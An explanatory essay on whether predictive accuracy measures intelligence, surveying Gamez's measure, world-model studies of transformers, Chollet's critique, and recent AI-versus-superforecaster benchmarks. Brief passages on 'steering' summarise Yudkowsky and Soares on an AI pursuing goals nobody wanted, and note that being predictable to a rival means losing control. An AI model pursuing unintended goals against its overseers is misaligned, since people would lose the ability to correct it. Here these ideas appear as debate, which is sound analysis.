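In *P*, Gamez (2025) offers a measure of intelligence that he hopes will rank humans, animals and AIs on one scale. He thinks it is a mistake to measure intelligence by reward. If two agents want to move a heavy rock 50 metres and both work out how, but only one is strong enough, a measure based on reward rates that one as more intelligent, although they differ only in strength. He also objects that a machine could achieve trivial goals without any intelligence, or could raise its own reward variable without doing anything in the world.

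His 2021 paper sets out an earlier version in full. It grades an agent on predictions about its own internal states, such as its sensor readings, because different agents perceive the same room differently. It would be unfair to mark a person down for failing to predict smells that only a dog can detect. For each situation the agent can tell apart, the measure compares the probabilities the agent predicted with those that actually occur. The comparison uses the Hellinger distance H, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. For probabilities pᵢ and qᵢ,

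H = √(½ Σ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)²).

Each prediction earns 1 − H, and the measure adds these up.

Simple environments are easier to predict, so the measure multiplies the agent's total score by the compressed length of its predictions divided by their original length. This ratio is higher when the predictions are harder to compress. To adjust for overlap between environments, the measure then multiplies the score by their joint complexity divided by the sum of their separate complexities. For two nearly identical mazes this second factor is about ½, so an agent that earns 100 points in each keeps about 100 of its 200 points, while it would keep about 200 if the mazes had nothing in common. In practice, a compression program approximates Kolmogorov complexity, so the result depends on the program used.

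Gamez calls the final score crystallized intelligence and the rate at which it rises fluid intelligence. Psychologists use the first term for stored knowledge and the second for the ability to solve new problems.

Gamez tested the 2021 version on a simulated agent in a maze. The agent can turn or jump forward, and it senses whether its own square and those in front and to either side contain a wall, a reward or nothing. It predicts its next sensor readings from experience, and when it has none, it treats every reading as equally likely. Gamez first switched learning off and had the agent try every move in every position to find the true probabilities. He then switched learning on and tracked both scores as the agent explored. The 2025 paper reports two experiments, one with an agent in a virtual maze and one with an agent that predicts time series, and describes both as tests of practical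 feasibility. They show that one can calculate the measure for small systems, but not whether a higher score goes with more intelligence in any other sense.

Under the 2021 equations, random guessing can score higher than perfect prediction. For example, if a light alternates between red and green, an agent that predicts it perfectly makes very regular predictions. These might compress to 1% of their length, so the agent scores about 0.01 per prediction. An agent that guesses red or green at random is right half the time, and its guesses don't compress, so it scores about 0.5. Gamez noticed that random guessing earns credit and suggests subtracting that amount, which would reduce the guesser's score to about zero. He also worries about a system that fills its memory with counters and correctly predicts that each will go up by one, so he proposes counting internal states only to the extent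 that they are connected to the environment.

The rule for comparing probabilities also works poorly for events that happen only once, which include most events people want to forecast. Gamez could find the true probabilities in the maze by trying every move, but a one-time event provides only an outcome to compare with the forecast. Used this way, 1 − H rewards overconfidence, as the naive scoring rule does. A forecaster who believes an event is 80% likely can expect a score of 0.59 for reporting 80% and 0.80 for reporting 100%. Anyone applying the measure to wars or elections would need to replace this rule.

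*On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), which defends an extended version of the predictive hypothesis, questions Gamez's claim that an AI's predictive ability is equivalent to its ability to achieve goals. The claim may hold for a system with a single job, such as labelling images, where the output is the prediction, but it is much less obvious for an agent that pursues many goals or sets new ones.

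Gamez treats intelligence as relative to a set of environments. In 2021 he argued that existing AI systems were no threat, despite superhuman scores in their own fields, because they predicted poorly in areas such as human psychology and computer hacking. His reasoning is useful whether or not that conclusion still holds. It suggests that when assessing danger we should look at an AI's predictive ability in each area, since a single overall score could hide how well it predicts in the areas where it could do harm.

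### Prediction in brains

Another reason to link prediction with intelligence is that brains may work by predicting. Jeff Hawkins, an engineer who turned to brain research, popularised this idea from neuroscience in *On Intelligence* (2004). He asks readers to imagine that someone has secretly altered their front door, perhaps by moving the knob or changing the door's weight. They would notice as soon as they reached for it. Hawkins argues that this is possible only if the brain constantly predicts what it is about to feel, since nobody runs through a list of a door's properties on coming home.

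The theory of predictive processing describes how this might work. In this theory, each level of the brain predicts the activity of the level below. The lower level compares the prediction with the input it receives and passes the error up, and the higher level uses the error to revise its model. Gamez notes that this would explain why the brain has more connections running down from higher levels than up from lower ones. He also concedes that there is "little evidence" for predictive theories of the brain, although his own measure draws on them.

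Tjøstheim and Stephens (2022) rely more on evolution. Nerves and muscles take time to respond, so an animal that only reacted to the present would often be too late. A lion has to run towards where the antelope will be. Animals that predict more accurately therefore tend to survive, so Tjøstheim and Stephens propose that we can approximate intelligence as accurate prediction. By accurate they mean both right and specific. Predicting that an antelope will come to the waterhole at dawn is more accurate, in this sense, than predicting that some animal will come today.

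They reserve "general intelligence" for the ability to carry accurate predictions from one context to another. They cite a study by Audet and colleagues, which found that urban finches were better than rural ones at solving problems and at dropping a learned rule once it stopped working. Both kinds of bird predict their surroundings well enough to live in them, but the urban birds' skills apply more broadly. This distinction helps the theory deal with the obvious objection that an animal can predict a stable environment very accurately with a few fixed habits.

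A follow-up, *Intelligent Behaviour as Adaptive Control Guided by Accurate Prediction* (2025), gives prediction a more modest role, as a tool for control, and states that "prediction alone is not sufficient". An organism can reduce its prediction errors either by revising its model or by acting to make the world fit the model. When a person gets cold, for instance, her brain works much like a thermostat and makes her shiver until she is warm again. An intelligent animal also has to apply abstract lessons to new concrete situations. A crow that hides its food under leaves in a forest has to hide it another way when it moves to a riverbed.

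The paper argues that LLMs are bad at this step because they learn from fixed data and have no bodies. One of its examples is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of visual puzzles that François Chollet designed to accompany his measure of intelligence, which scores how efficiently a system learns. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) that the model of that name scored 97.5% on the first version. That result weakens this part of the argument because the puzzles no longer separate people from machines, though a body might still matter for other things.

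The evolutionary version also changes what counts as a good prediction. According to the paper, the accuracy of an organism's prediction depends on how useful it is for action, given what the organism needs. By this standard, a tick that drops at the right moment to land on a passing mammal has made an excellent prediction, even though it knows almost nothing about mammals.

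## Where predictive accuracy and intelligence come apart

The tick predicts one thing very accurately, but few people would call it intelligent, which is awkward for anyone who measures intelligence by accuracy. Defenders of the measure can answer that the tick predicts almost nothing else, so it would score low on a broad test. The more serious objections concern systems that predict well over a wide range and still seem to lack something that intelligence requires.

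### A machine that looks everything up

The philosopher Ned Block described an extreme case in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). In it, programmers write down every sensible typed conversation that could take place within an hour and store them all in a machine. Each time a judge types a line, the machine finds a stored conversation that starts with everything typed so far and types the next line. The judge would think she was talking to an intelligent person. Block argued that the machine has the intelligence of a toaster, since the programmers did all the thinking in advance. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it.

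The same method works for forecasts. A program could store the true chance of rain on the day after every possible run of 100 wet and dry days. It would forecast as well as anyone could from such records, just by looking up the right number.

One objection is that nobody could build either machine. The weather table would need 2¹⁰⁰ rows, about 10³⁰, and every extra day of history would double that number. Block thought this was irrelevant because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and a definition of intelligence has to make sense for possible machines as well as actual ones.

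People who equate intelligence with compression have a better reply, because an enormous table would score terribly under the Hutter Prize's rules, which count the program's size. But if they count size, they concede most of Block's point, because they are judging a machine partly by what is inside it.

A small program can make good predictions about a game in most positions without tracking the state of the board. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of Connect 4 with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which play continues until the board is full. A program that ignores the board and gives every column a one-in-seven chance will predict only legal moves in more than 99% of positions. If the players choose columns at random, its probabilities are exactly right until the first column fills.

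### Taxi routes and street maps

Vafa and colleagues looked for the same fault in models that predict taxi routes. They generated routes through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and wrote each as a list of directions, such as north or southwest. They then trained three transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict the next direction. One learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after the researchers randomly altered the street lengths, and the third from random walks.

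All three models predicted a legal next turn almost 100% of the time. The first model also found the shortest route for 97% of new origin-destination pairs.

The researchers tested whether the models had a coherent map by comparing different routes to the same intersection, with the same final destination. The same continuations are legal after either route, so a model with a coherent map should accept the same ones after both. The three models scored 0.10, 0.05 and 0.50 on a scale where the true map scores 1. When the researchers drew the street map implied by the third model's routes, it included streets with impossible orientations and flyovers above other streets.

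Detours also led to invalid routes. In one test, each turn had a 1% chance of being a detour, meaning the researchers replaced the model's choice with the legal turn it ranked lowest. The model that had learned from shortest routes then produced valid routes 66% of the time, down from 99%. The random-walk model coped much better and still produced valid routes 51% of the time when three turns in four were detours.

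Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, weakened this evidence that a model can predict well without a map by examining the internal activity of the random-walk model. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell from this activity when the taxi was there, with at least 90% accuracy. To test whether the model used this information, they took cases where the taxi was one move from its destination and edited the model's activity to represent a different intersection, from which another move would be correct. The model switched to that move in 93% of 200 cases, compared with 8% when they inserted a random intersection and none when they made no edit.

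Beckmann and colleagues conclude that the model has a good map but sometimes loses track of the taxi's position on it. The model stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns of activity. When the signal for the taxi's true position weakens, the pattern for another intersection can take over, and the model may propose a turn that is legal at that intersection but not at the taxi's actual location. This happens mostly in unfamiliar situations, such as when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 from its destination. Such situations made up 0.1% of states in ordinary rides and 5.4% in the harder tests. Artificially strengthening the position signal raised the share of hard rides with no illegal move from 91.5% to 97.3%.

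The other two models don't seem to have a good map at all. The last column of the table below comes from Beckmann and colleagues, and the other figures come from Vafa and colleagues.

| Routes the model learned from | Legal next turn | Same-continuation score | Valid routes with 10% detours | Intersections readable from internal activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | about 100% | 0.10 | 6% | 12.7% |
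| Shortest, altered street lengths | about 100% | 0.05 | 4% | 17.1% |
| Random walks | about 100% | 0.50 | 100% | 99.6% |

These results support those who defend predictive accuracy as a measure of intelligence. The ordinary test didn't distinguish the three models, but the test with detours did, and the model with the good map did best. If researchers test a system under sufficiently varied conditions, its accuracy should fall wherever it lacks understanding.

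Even under altered conditions, accuracy doesn't measure understanding alone. In a severe detour test, a smaller random-walk model completed 77.5% of rides, compared with 63.1% for the large one, although the smaller model's internal map was no better. It was apparently more reliable at keeping track of its position.

### Orbits and the law of gravity

Naming a legal turn is a fairly easy test because several turns may be legal. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues used a harder test. They trained a transformer on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated sequences, each from a different solar system. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions in systems it hadn't seen.

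The researchers tested whether the model had learned Newton's law of gravity from the orbits. They trained it further on the true gravitational forces, then used software to search for the formula that best described its answers. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. For one sample of solar systems, the best-fitting formula was cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which does not include distance. The software found a different formula for each of five samples, and all were wrong. When the researchers repeated the test with a comparison model that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities, the software found Newton's law every time.

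An experiment with the board game Othello suggests that such models instead learn little more than their training task requires. Vafa and colleagues trained a model to predict moves and then had it reconstruct the board. It often got the board wrong, but in a way that left the list of legal moves correct.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the orbit model's failure to the form of its data. The original study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins with unrelated labels, so the model had to learn which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues used plain coordinates in a simplified version of the problem, and added noise during training so that the model learned to recover from small errors.

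They then varied how many past positions the model received as input. With 100, its internal activity encoded the shape of the elliptical orbit almost perfectly, but the gravitational force only roughly. With only two, the reverse was true. The first model resembles Kepler, who described the planets' paths as ellipses, and the second resembles Newton, who explained them by a force.

The Keplerian model predicted more accurately because fitting a curve to many points made it less sensitive to noise. Ranking by accuracy would therefore place it above the model that had learned the force. This is a problem for the claim that accuracy measures understanding, though it would be odd to call Kepler's method unintelligent.

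A defender can again ask for a harder test, such as one where collisions knock planets onto new paths. After a collision, the Newtonian model needs only two new positions to predict the planet's path, while the Keplerian model would still be using points from the old orbit. A test with enough collisions might well reverse the ranking. Liu and colleagues expect something similar, though they present it as speculation.

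The problem with this reply is that we can only score forecasters on conditions that occur. A good record on past elections doesn't show how well a system would predict if a country changed its voting rules. The defender has to say that intelligence goes with accuracy across many possible conditions, including some that have never happened. Researchers can create those conditions in a simulated city, but not for wars and elections.

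### Skill that developers can buy

François Chollet, who designed the visual puzzles mentioned in the previous section, argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that it is a mistake to measure intelligence by skill of any kind. He says developers can give a machine as much skill as they like through training data or built-in knowledge, so a skilful machine may be bad at handling anything new.

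He says people miss this because skill is good evidence of intelligence in humans. Nobody is born knowing chess, so someone who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn. A chess program may have no such ability, because its programmers supplied the intelligence. By the same reasoning, Musk's advice to ask how good someone's predictions are works better for people than for AI. A person who forecasts wars well learned to do so from a limited amount of reading, whereas an LLM may have trained on more text than anyone could read in many lifetimes.

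Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) paraphrases his measure as the speed of learning divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure that the learning required.

A defender of predictive accuracy can reply that a forecasting test also rewards fast learning if scoring starts early enough. Suppose two systems answer 2,000 questions that follow a hidden rule, which one system learns after 10 questions and the other after 1,000. Each gives the correct answer a 50% chance until it learns the rule and 90% afterwards, so its log penalty falls from 1 bit per question to about 0.15. Both systems get a penalty of 152 bits on the last 1,000 questions, but over all 2,000 the fast learner's penalty is 312 bits and the slow learner's is 1,152.

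Scoring from the start answers half of the objection. It penalizes a system for the experience it needs, but doesn't adjust for knowledge the system already has. A third system whose developers had programmed in the rule would have the lowest penalty, 304 bits, without learning anything.

In *Foundational Requirements for Artificial General Intelligence*, Šprogar (2025) tries to close this gap with a set of prediction tests. Systems must predict sequences of arbitrary ten-bit patterns, which limits the value of prior training, and must start without knowledge of their environment. Šprogar regards prediction as necessary but not sufficient for general intelligence, and admits that developers who knew the tests could build an unintelligent system that passed them. But requiring a blank start may be too strict. Chollet thinks the human mind is probably not a blank slate, so the requirement could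 exclude humans, the one clear example of general intelligence we have.

Other writers have accepted parts of Chollet's view. *Is Complexity an Illusion?* (2024) criticises the idea that compression is intelligence, and measures intelligence by how few examples a system needs to generalise. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his proposal, doubts that efficient learning covers everything people mean by intelligence, but agrees that it is a sign of intelligence.

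Chollet's distinction matters less if we are worried about losing to a machine. A chess program still wins even if it needed millions of games to become skilled. How fast it learns becomes important when its opponent can change the rules.

### Prediction and steering

Even a fast learner with excellent forecasts might choose badly. Suppose Maria and Tom both think there is a 30% chance of rain. Maria would lose 10 points of comfort by getting soaked and 2 by carrying an umbrella. She expects to lose 3 points without the umbrella, so she takes it. Tom would also lose 2 points by carrying an umbrella, but he minds getting soaked half as much. He expects to lose only 1.5 points without his, so he leaves it at home, and both of them have chosen well. If Maria left her umbrella at home, she would be choosing badly, but her Brier score, which measures the accuracy of her forecasts, wouldn't change.

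Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish two kinds of work, prediction and steering. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that minds with the same information tend towards the same forecasts as they get better at prediction, because they are all checking those forecasts against the same reality. Nothing similar makes their goals agree. For example, equally skilled generals on opposite sides of a war can want opposite things.

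They support this with a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Roughly, an agent that doesn't waste opportunities acts as if it had probabilities for what will happen and a utility function, which describes how it trades outcomes off against each other. (Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, and Leonard Savage later derived both the probabilities and the utility function from an agent's choices.) Observations can show that the probabilities are wrong, but not that the utility function is.

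The difference matters to people who build AI because more data and computing power may automatically fix a system's bad forecasts, but making the system more capable doesn't fix a goal that nobody wanted.

An agent with a perfect predictor may still have too many options to consider. This is a problem for anyone who uses Gamez's argument about a perfect predictor to defend the view that prediction is enough. A plan with 40 steps and ten choices at each step has 10⁴⁰ versions. Even if the predictor could assess a million of them every second, checking them all would take far longer than the age of the universe. So the agent also has to work out which plans are worth assessing, and that is part of steering.

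A clever user could ask a better question at each step: "If I do this and plan as well as possible afterwards, how likely am I to succeed?" She would need only 400 answers, ten for each step. But to give them, the predictor would have to work out what the best later plans would achieve, so it would be doing the planning for her.

The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reaches a similar conclusion from the other direction, arguing that very good prediction requires steering. Predicting the physical world may require experiments, and a physicist who finds halfway through one that her magnets are too weak has to change her plan. Even deciding what to think about next takes some strategy. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that developers can't make a superintelligence trustworthy by building one that only predicts.

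This is plausible for difficult questions that a system has to investigate itself, but less convincing when others supply the system's data. Meteorologists planned the satellites and weather stations that supply forecasting models, so the models can be very accurate without planning anything. A high score is therefore better evidence that a system can plan when the system had to find its own information.

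### Adding results to the measure

If choosing well is part of intelligence, a measure could include it directly. In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Joseph Chen compares six definitions using criteria from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. Carnap held that a scientific definition of a vague term can be more or less satisfactory, rather than right or wrong. It should be close to ordinary usage, exact, useful for finding general laws, and simple. Defining intelligence as the time someone takes to run 100 metres would be exact but far from ordinary usage.

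Chen finds that definitions based on prediction explain a lot and are practical to test, but don't explain how predictions lead to behaviour and benefits. His extended predictive hypothesis therefore defines intelligence as the ability to predict accurately combined with "gainability", the ability to benefit from those predictions. This definition would distinguish Maria with her umbrella from Maria without it.

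The addition brings back Gamez's objection that measures based on reward can confuse intelligence with strength. They can confuse it with wealth in the same way. Suppose a contract that pays $1 costs 50 cents, and two investors know that it has a 60% chance of paying out. If one stakes $1,000 and the other $100,000, the first can expect to gain $200 and the second $20,000. Comparing their returns per dollar would rate them equally. But people also use physical strength, friends and political office to benefit from their predictions, and these have no unit as convenient as the dollar.

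McCane (2026), in *Intervention Complexity as a Canonical Reward and a Measure of Intelligence*, tries to remove a different arbitrary choice, the decision about what earns reward in Legg and Hutter's measure. McCane derives the reward from the environment itself, roughly by measuring how much of a resource, such as actions, running time, energy or program length, it takes to bring something about. In a maze, for instance, one might count the moves needed to reach each square.

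McCane then measures an agent's intelligence by how close it comes to the best possible performance and how quickly it improves with experience. The second measure covers part of what Chollet wanted. The choice of resource still matters a great deal, because computers can efficiently calculate the version that counts actions, but no program can calculate the version based on program length without outside help.

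*Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (Chattopadhyay, 2026) measures a system's effects more directly, by how much the system raises the probability of outcomes that are possible but would otherwise be rare. Loose bricks almost never form a house by themselves, but a builder can make it nearly certain that they will. An astronomer who predicts an eclipse scores nothing on this measure, because the prediction doesn't make the eclipse more likely.

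A measure of intelligence based on effect would give a thermostat some credit for keeping a room warm, and it would be strange if the thermostat scored higher than the astronomer. Chattopadhyay starts from the premise that an intelligent system must model the world and its own place in it, which would probably exclude the thermostat. But this premise brings something very close to prediction back into the theory. As measures of intelligence, effect and prediction seem to need each other about equally.

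### What is left of the first claim

Predictive accuracy is not an adequate definition of intelligence if two agents can predict equally well but differ in intelligence. It can still be a useful indicator if such cases are uncommon among the agents people want to compare.

Maria's umbrella is a stronger objection to the definition than Block's machine. Carnap allowed scientific definitions to depart from ordinary usage, as zoologists did when they stopped counting whales as fish. A defender could therefore accept that Block's machine is intelligent, as a strange consequence of an otherwise useful definition. Cases like Maria's, in which someone predicts correctly and still chooses badly, are much harder to dismiss because they are so common.

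Neither case weakens accuracy much as an indicator of intelligence, because nobody can build Block's machine, and people who foresee the consequences of their choices probably choose better on average. But the taxi and orbit studies show that a system can score high under familiar conditions despite large gaps, which limits accuracy as an indicator. Testing under varied conditions reduces this problem.

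For anyone who thinks of intelligence as the ability to learn, Chollet's objection rules out defining it as predictive accuracy. It also means scores are hard to compare when systems have had very different amounts of data, as is usual when people compare themselves with AI. Forecasting scores are therefore more useful for comparing two people, or two models with similar training, than for comparing a person with a model.

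The argument that being predictable to a rival means losing control might not need the claim that predictive accuracy measures intelligence, at least in its original form. A rival that could look up a woman's next move in an enormous table would foresee it as well as a rival that understood her. Its lack of understanding wouldn't protect her unless she did something the table didn't cover. She would be safer if her rival could foresee her moves but was bad at deciding how to respond.

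## What forecasting tests show about people and AI systems

If predictive accuracy is a useful indicator of intelligence, people who do well on intelligence tests should tend to forecast well, and AI models that do well on other tests should too. Researchers have better evidence about people than about models, even though the best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people.

### Accuracy and intelligence in people

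The best-known evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, which psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock helped lead. It competed in a tournament run from 2011 to 2015 by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. Volunteers gave probabilities for events in world politics and could revise them until each question closed.

Mellers and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, studied 743 participants who made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events over two years. Participants who scored higher on a test of fluid intelligence also forecast more accurately, but the correlation was only about 0.2, so test scores accounted for about 4% (0.2 squared) of the variation in accuracy. The link is probably stronger in the general population, because the volunteers were more intelligent than average and a correlation shrinks when people in a sample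 have similar scores.

How often people updated their forecasts mattered more, with a correlation of about 0.5. This is partly because the project scored forecasts over the whole time a question was open, so people who updated after each piece of news were using better information than those who answered only once. Someone of ordinary intelligence who kept updating could therefore score better than a much more intelligent person who didn't.

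The project also ran experiments that assigned some participants to training or to teams. According to Chang and colleagues (2016), less than an hour of training in probabilistic reasoning improved Brier scores by 6% to 11%. Working in teams also improved accuracy. Such brief training presumably did not make participants more intelligent, so accuracy can rise by a useful amount without an increase in intelligence.

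The project put its top 2% of forecasters into elite teams and called them superforecasters. A study by Mellers and colleagues, described in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, found that superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead. Tetlock and Dan Gardner report in *Superforecasting* (2015) that superforecasters scored higher than about 80% of the population on tests of intelligence and knowledge, while regular participants scored higher than about 70%. That gap looks too small to explain such a large difference in foresight. A good forecasting record therefore seems to be weak evidence of high intelligence and better evidence of good habits.

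### Testing AI on events that haven't happened

Testing an AI model on past events is hard because it may have read the answers during training. Live tests avoid this by asking about events that haven't happened yet. Metaculus (2026) gives this as a main advantage of FutureEval, its own test of AI forecasting, and Epoch AI likewise says that ForecastBench carries no risk of contamination from training data. Exam-style tests can't rule out that risk. But in a live test, a model can still copy other people's forecasts of an event it knows nothing about.

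Results from Prophet Arena, the test built on Kalshi's markets, show how much copying could matter. These are the Brier scores of the five models in Yang and colleagues' main comparison, on events that resolved before 11 October 2025.

| Forecaster | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 |
| Market price | 0.187 |
| Grok-4 | 0.189 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 |
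| Llama-4-Scout | 0.219 |

The gap between GPT-5 and the market is well within the margin of error, about 0.006 for each. More importantly, every model had received the market prices. A one-line program that repeated the price, which nobody would call intelligent, would have beaten four of the five models.

All five models were better calibrated than the market, though Gemini only barely. But none would have made money under the standard betting rule. Even GPT-5 would have got back only 94 cents for each dollar bet.

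Yang and colleagues also looked for what was holding the models back. On a sample of 100 events, the models forecast best with both news and market prices, and worst with neither. The researchers also found weaknesses in the models' memory of events from before their training cutoffs. Llama-4-Scout and Gemini 2.5 Flash claimed to recognise events in every category, but nearly everything they recalled about weather and politics was wrong. GPT-5 was more careful, and was right about every economic and political event it claimed to remember. Even correct memories could be imprecise about dates, which is a problem for forecasting questions with deadlines. Asked which song topped the American charts on 13 July 2023, Gemini named the right one but took it from the chart dated 15 July.

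FutureX, which Zeng and colleagues introduced in 2025, also uses live events. According to Yang and colleagues' comparison of such tests, it requires definite answers rather than probabilities, so it measures only raw accuracy.

### Whether AI has caught up with superforecasters

The ForecastBench test compares AI systems directly with superforecasters. It uses market questions, which come from platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus, and dataset questions, which software generates from records such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflicts. Dataset questions suit AI because a forecaster can answer many of them well by looking up how often a number has risen in the past. Market questions more often concern one-off events and need more judgement.

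Superforecasters still led on both kinds of question in March 2026, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. By July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

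"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal". The p-value for Cassi's system was 0.41, meaning that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to the superforecasters 41% of the time. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was between 14% and 16%. These results are compatible with equal accuracy, but also with a modest human lead that the test was too small to detect.

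Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the humans "left the track two years ago". The Forecasting Research Institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and uses statistical extrapolation to extend their comparison with AI systems to new questions. Good Judgment has a commercial interest, but its objection is sound. The institute itself says the extrapolation grows less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

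A reader of an earlier Forecasting Research Institute announcement raised the opposite objection, that comparing a single model with the median of many superforecasters is unfair to the model. The median usually beats most of the individual forecasters, because their errors partly cancel. Cassi's system gets some of the same benefit by combining forecasts from several models, so its comparison with the human median is fairer.

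Copying is a problem here too, because the forecasters had been given market prices. Dominus (2026) compared ForecastBench's 527 forecasters with those prices. Of the forecasters with enough resolved market questions to test, 442 scored worse than the price, and none beat it once Dominus corrected for the number of tests. Without that correction, about 26 of 527 forecasters exactly as good as the price would seem to beat it by chance at the usual 5% threshold. A strict correction can hide a small but real advantage, so this doesn't prove that nobody had one.

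One of Cassi's systems and the superforecaster median came closest to beating the market price. They nearly tied on market questions, perhaps partly because both stay close to that price. If so, the near-tie is little evidence of how well either would do without a market to consult.

In Metaculus's FutureEval tournaments, a team of ten professional forecasters, called Pros, answers some of the same questions as the bots during the same season, so the bots are compared with new human forecasts rather than a frozen baseline. A bot is an AI model plus the software a developer has built around it. Metaculus hides the Pros' forecasts from the bots and uses separate questions to choose the ten bots for the opposing team. For yes/no questions, it uses the median of each team's forecasts.

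The table gives the bot team's average score against the Pros, where zero would be a tie.

| Season | Bot team's score | Did the Pros win by more than chance would explain? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

These scores are 100 times the difference between the teams' log scores on yes/no questions. A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the Pros did, for instance 49% where the Pros said 60%. A score of −1.25 means the bots' probability was typically about 1% lower.

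*Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) presents the spring result as a narrow human win. The Pros did better on 64% of the 99 shared questions, but the bots won many of their questions by larger margins, so the average scores were nearly even despite the Pros' clear lead in questions won.

In the summer, four of the ten Pros still beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Metaculus had projected in February 2026 that AI would pass its Pros by mid-2027, which now looks plausible. But passing them by a wide margin would contradict Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's prediction that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events.

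### The bot that won the Metaculus Cup

Metaculus also runs a seasonal cup open to anyone. On 5 September 2026 an AI won it for the first time, Hindustan Times reports. Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot in under 150 hours and spent about $2,000 on computing and data. It finished ahead of four startups that had together raised more than $15 million. Other bots came second and fifth, and humans came third and fourth.

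Hundreds of entrants forecast outcomes such as the price of Brent crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond one ship's passengers. The entrants who stayed closest to the truth for longest earned the most points. This scoring rewards frequent updating, which was associated with accuracy in the Good Judgment Project and which a bot can do easily at any hour.

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* says a typical forecasting cup has about fifty questions and emphasises the role of luck. If 200 people each guessed the results of 50 coin tosses, the best would typically get 34 or 35 right and would look far more skilled than someone who got 25. Cup entrants do have skill, but when hundreds compete over so few questions, the winner will usually have been lucky as well as skilled.

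Having three bots in the top five is stronger evidence than having one in first place, but perhaps not three times as strong, because most bots use the same few language models and so are likely to be right or wrong together.

The field was also weaker than a team of Pros. Hindustan Times notes that the humans who enter aren't necessarily the world's best, and that a four-month contest doesn't test multi-year forecasts. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) calls results like these "exhibition results" rather than strict head-to-head contests. Its author works with Preseen, one of the AI forecasting startups, so he had a reason to present them as more impressive.

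FutureEval's head-to-head matches are more informative, but luck is a problem there too. The spring score, based on 99 questions, had a margin of error of 3.6 points. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so Metaculus would need about 800 shared questions to reduce it to 1.25 points, the size of the Pros' lead.

Betting profits have a similar weakness, because big wins make the news and the many losses don't. One of Preseen's developers reportedly turned $35 into $1.94 million on Kalshi in seven months. People heard about it because it was the sixth-best return in the platform's history.

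Some tests make forecasters look similar because the questions are easy. Suppose everyone is almost certain of the answers to 90 of 100 questions, and on the other ten one forecaster averages a Brier score of 0.16 and another 0.25. Over all 100 questions they score about 0.016 and 0.025, so both look excellent, although the second did no better on the hard questions than someone who always says 50%. Good Judgment complains that the ForecastBench questions that had resolved leaned towards dataset questions and the shortest time horizons.

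### What the model contributes

A bot may win partly because of its scaffolding, the software that guides a model through research and combines its answers. If the scaffolding accounted for most of the bot's accuracy, that accuracy would be weak evidence of how intelligent the model is.

Wilson and Bash concluded from the tournament of early 2025 that the underlying model mattered most and that scaffolding, meaning prompts and other software built around the model, gave only marginal gains. Scaffolding has since become more important. Metaculus enters its own bots, which all use nearly the same simple prompt and a news summary. At least one of these bots finished in the top ten of every earlier tournament that Metaculus lists, and one came first in early 2025, but none reached the top ten in spring 2026. Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) estimates that good scaffolding improves forecasts as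 much as about nine months of progress in the underlying models, but only when the model is strong. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* puts general models about six months behind the specialised systems.

These estimates suggest that scaffolding gives developers an advantage that newer models soon erase. Liang's cheap bot fits this, since it relied on models that others had spent vast sums to train. Some of the startups' additions would also improve accuracy without making the systems more intelligent. Mantic, for example, buys data that the public models can't easily reach. Preseen's agents read election results in Amharic and followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels, but a person with a week and a good translator might have found the same facts.

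Averaging helps as well, but only among good forecasters. In spring 2026 the best single bot scored −4.5 against the Pros, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. The differences among those small teams were too noisy to show an ideal size. Large teams did worse, and in the summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1, compared with −0.26 for the top ten. Errors cancel when forecasters make different mistakes, but adding many weak forecasters mostly moves the median away from the truth.

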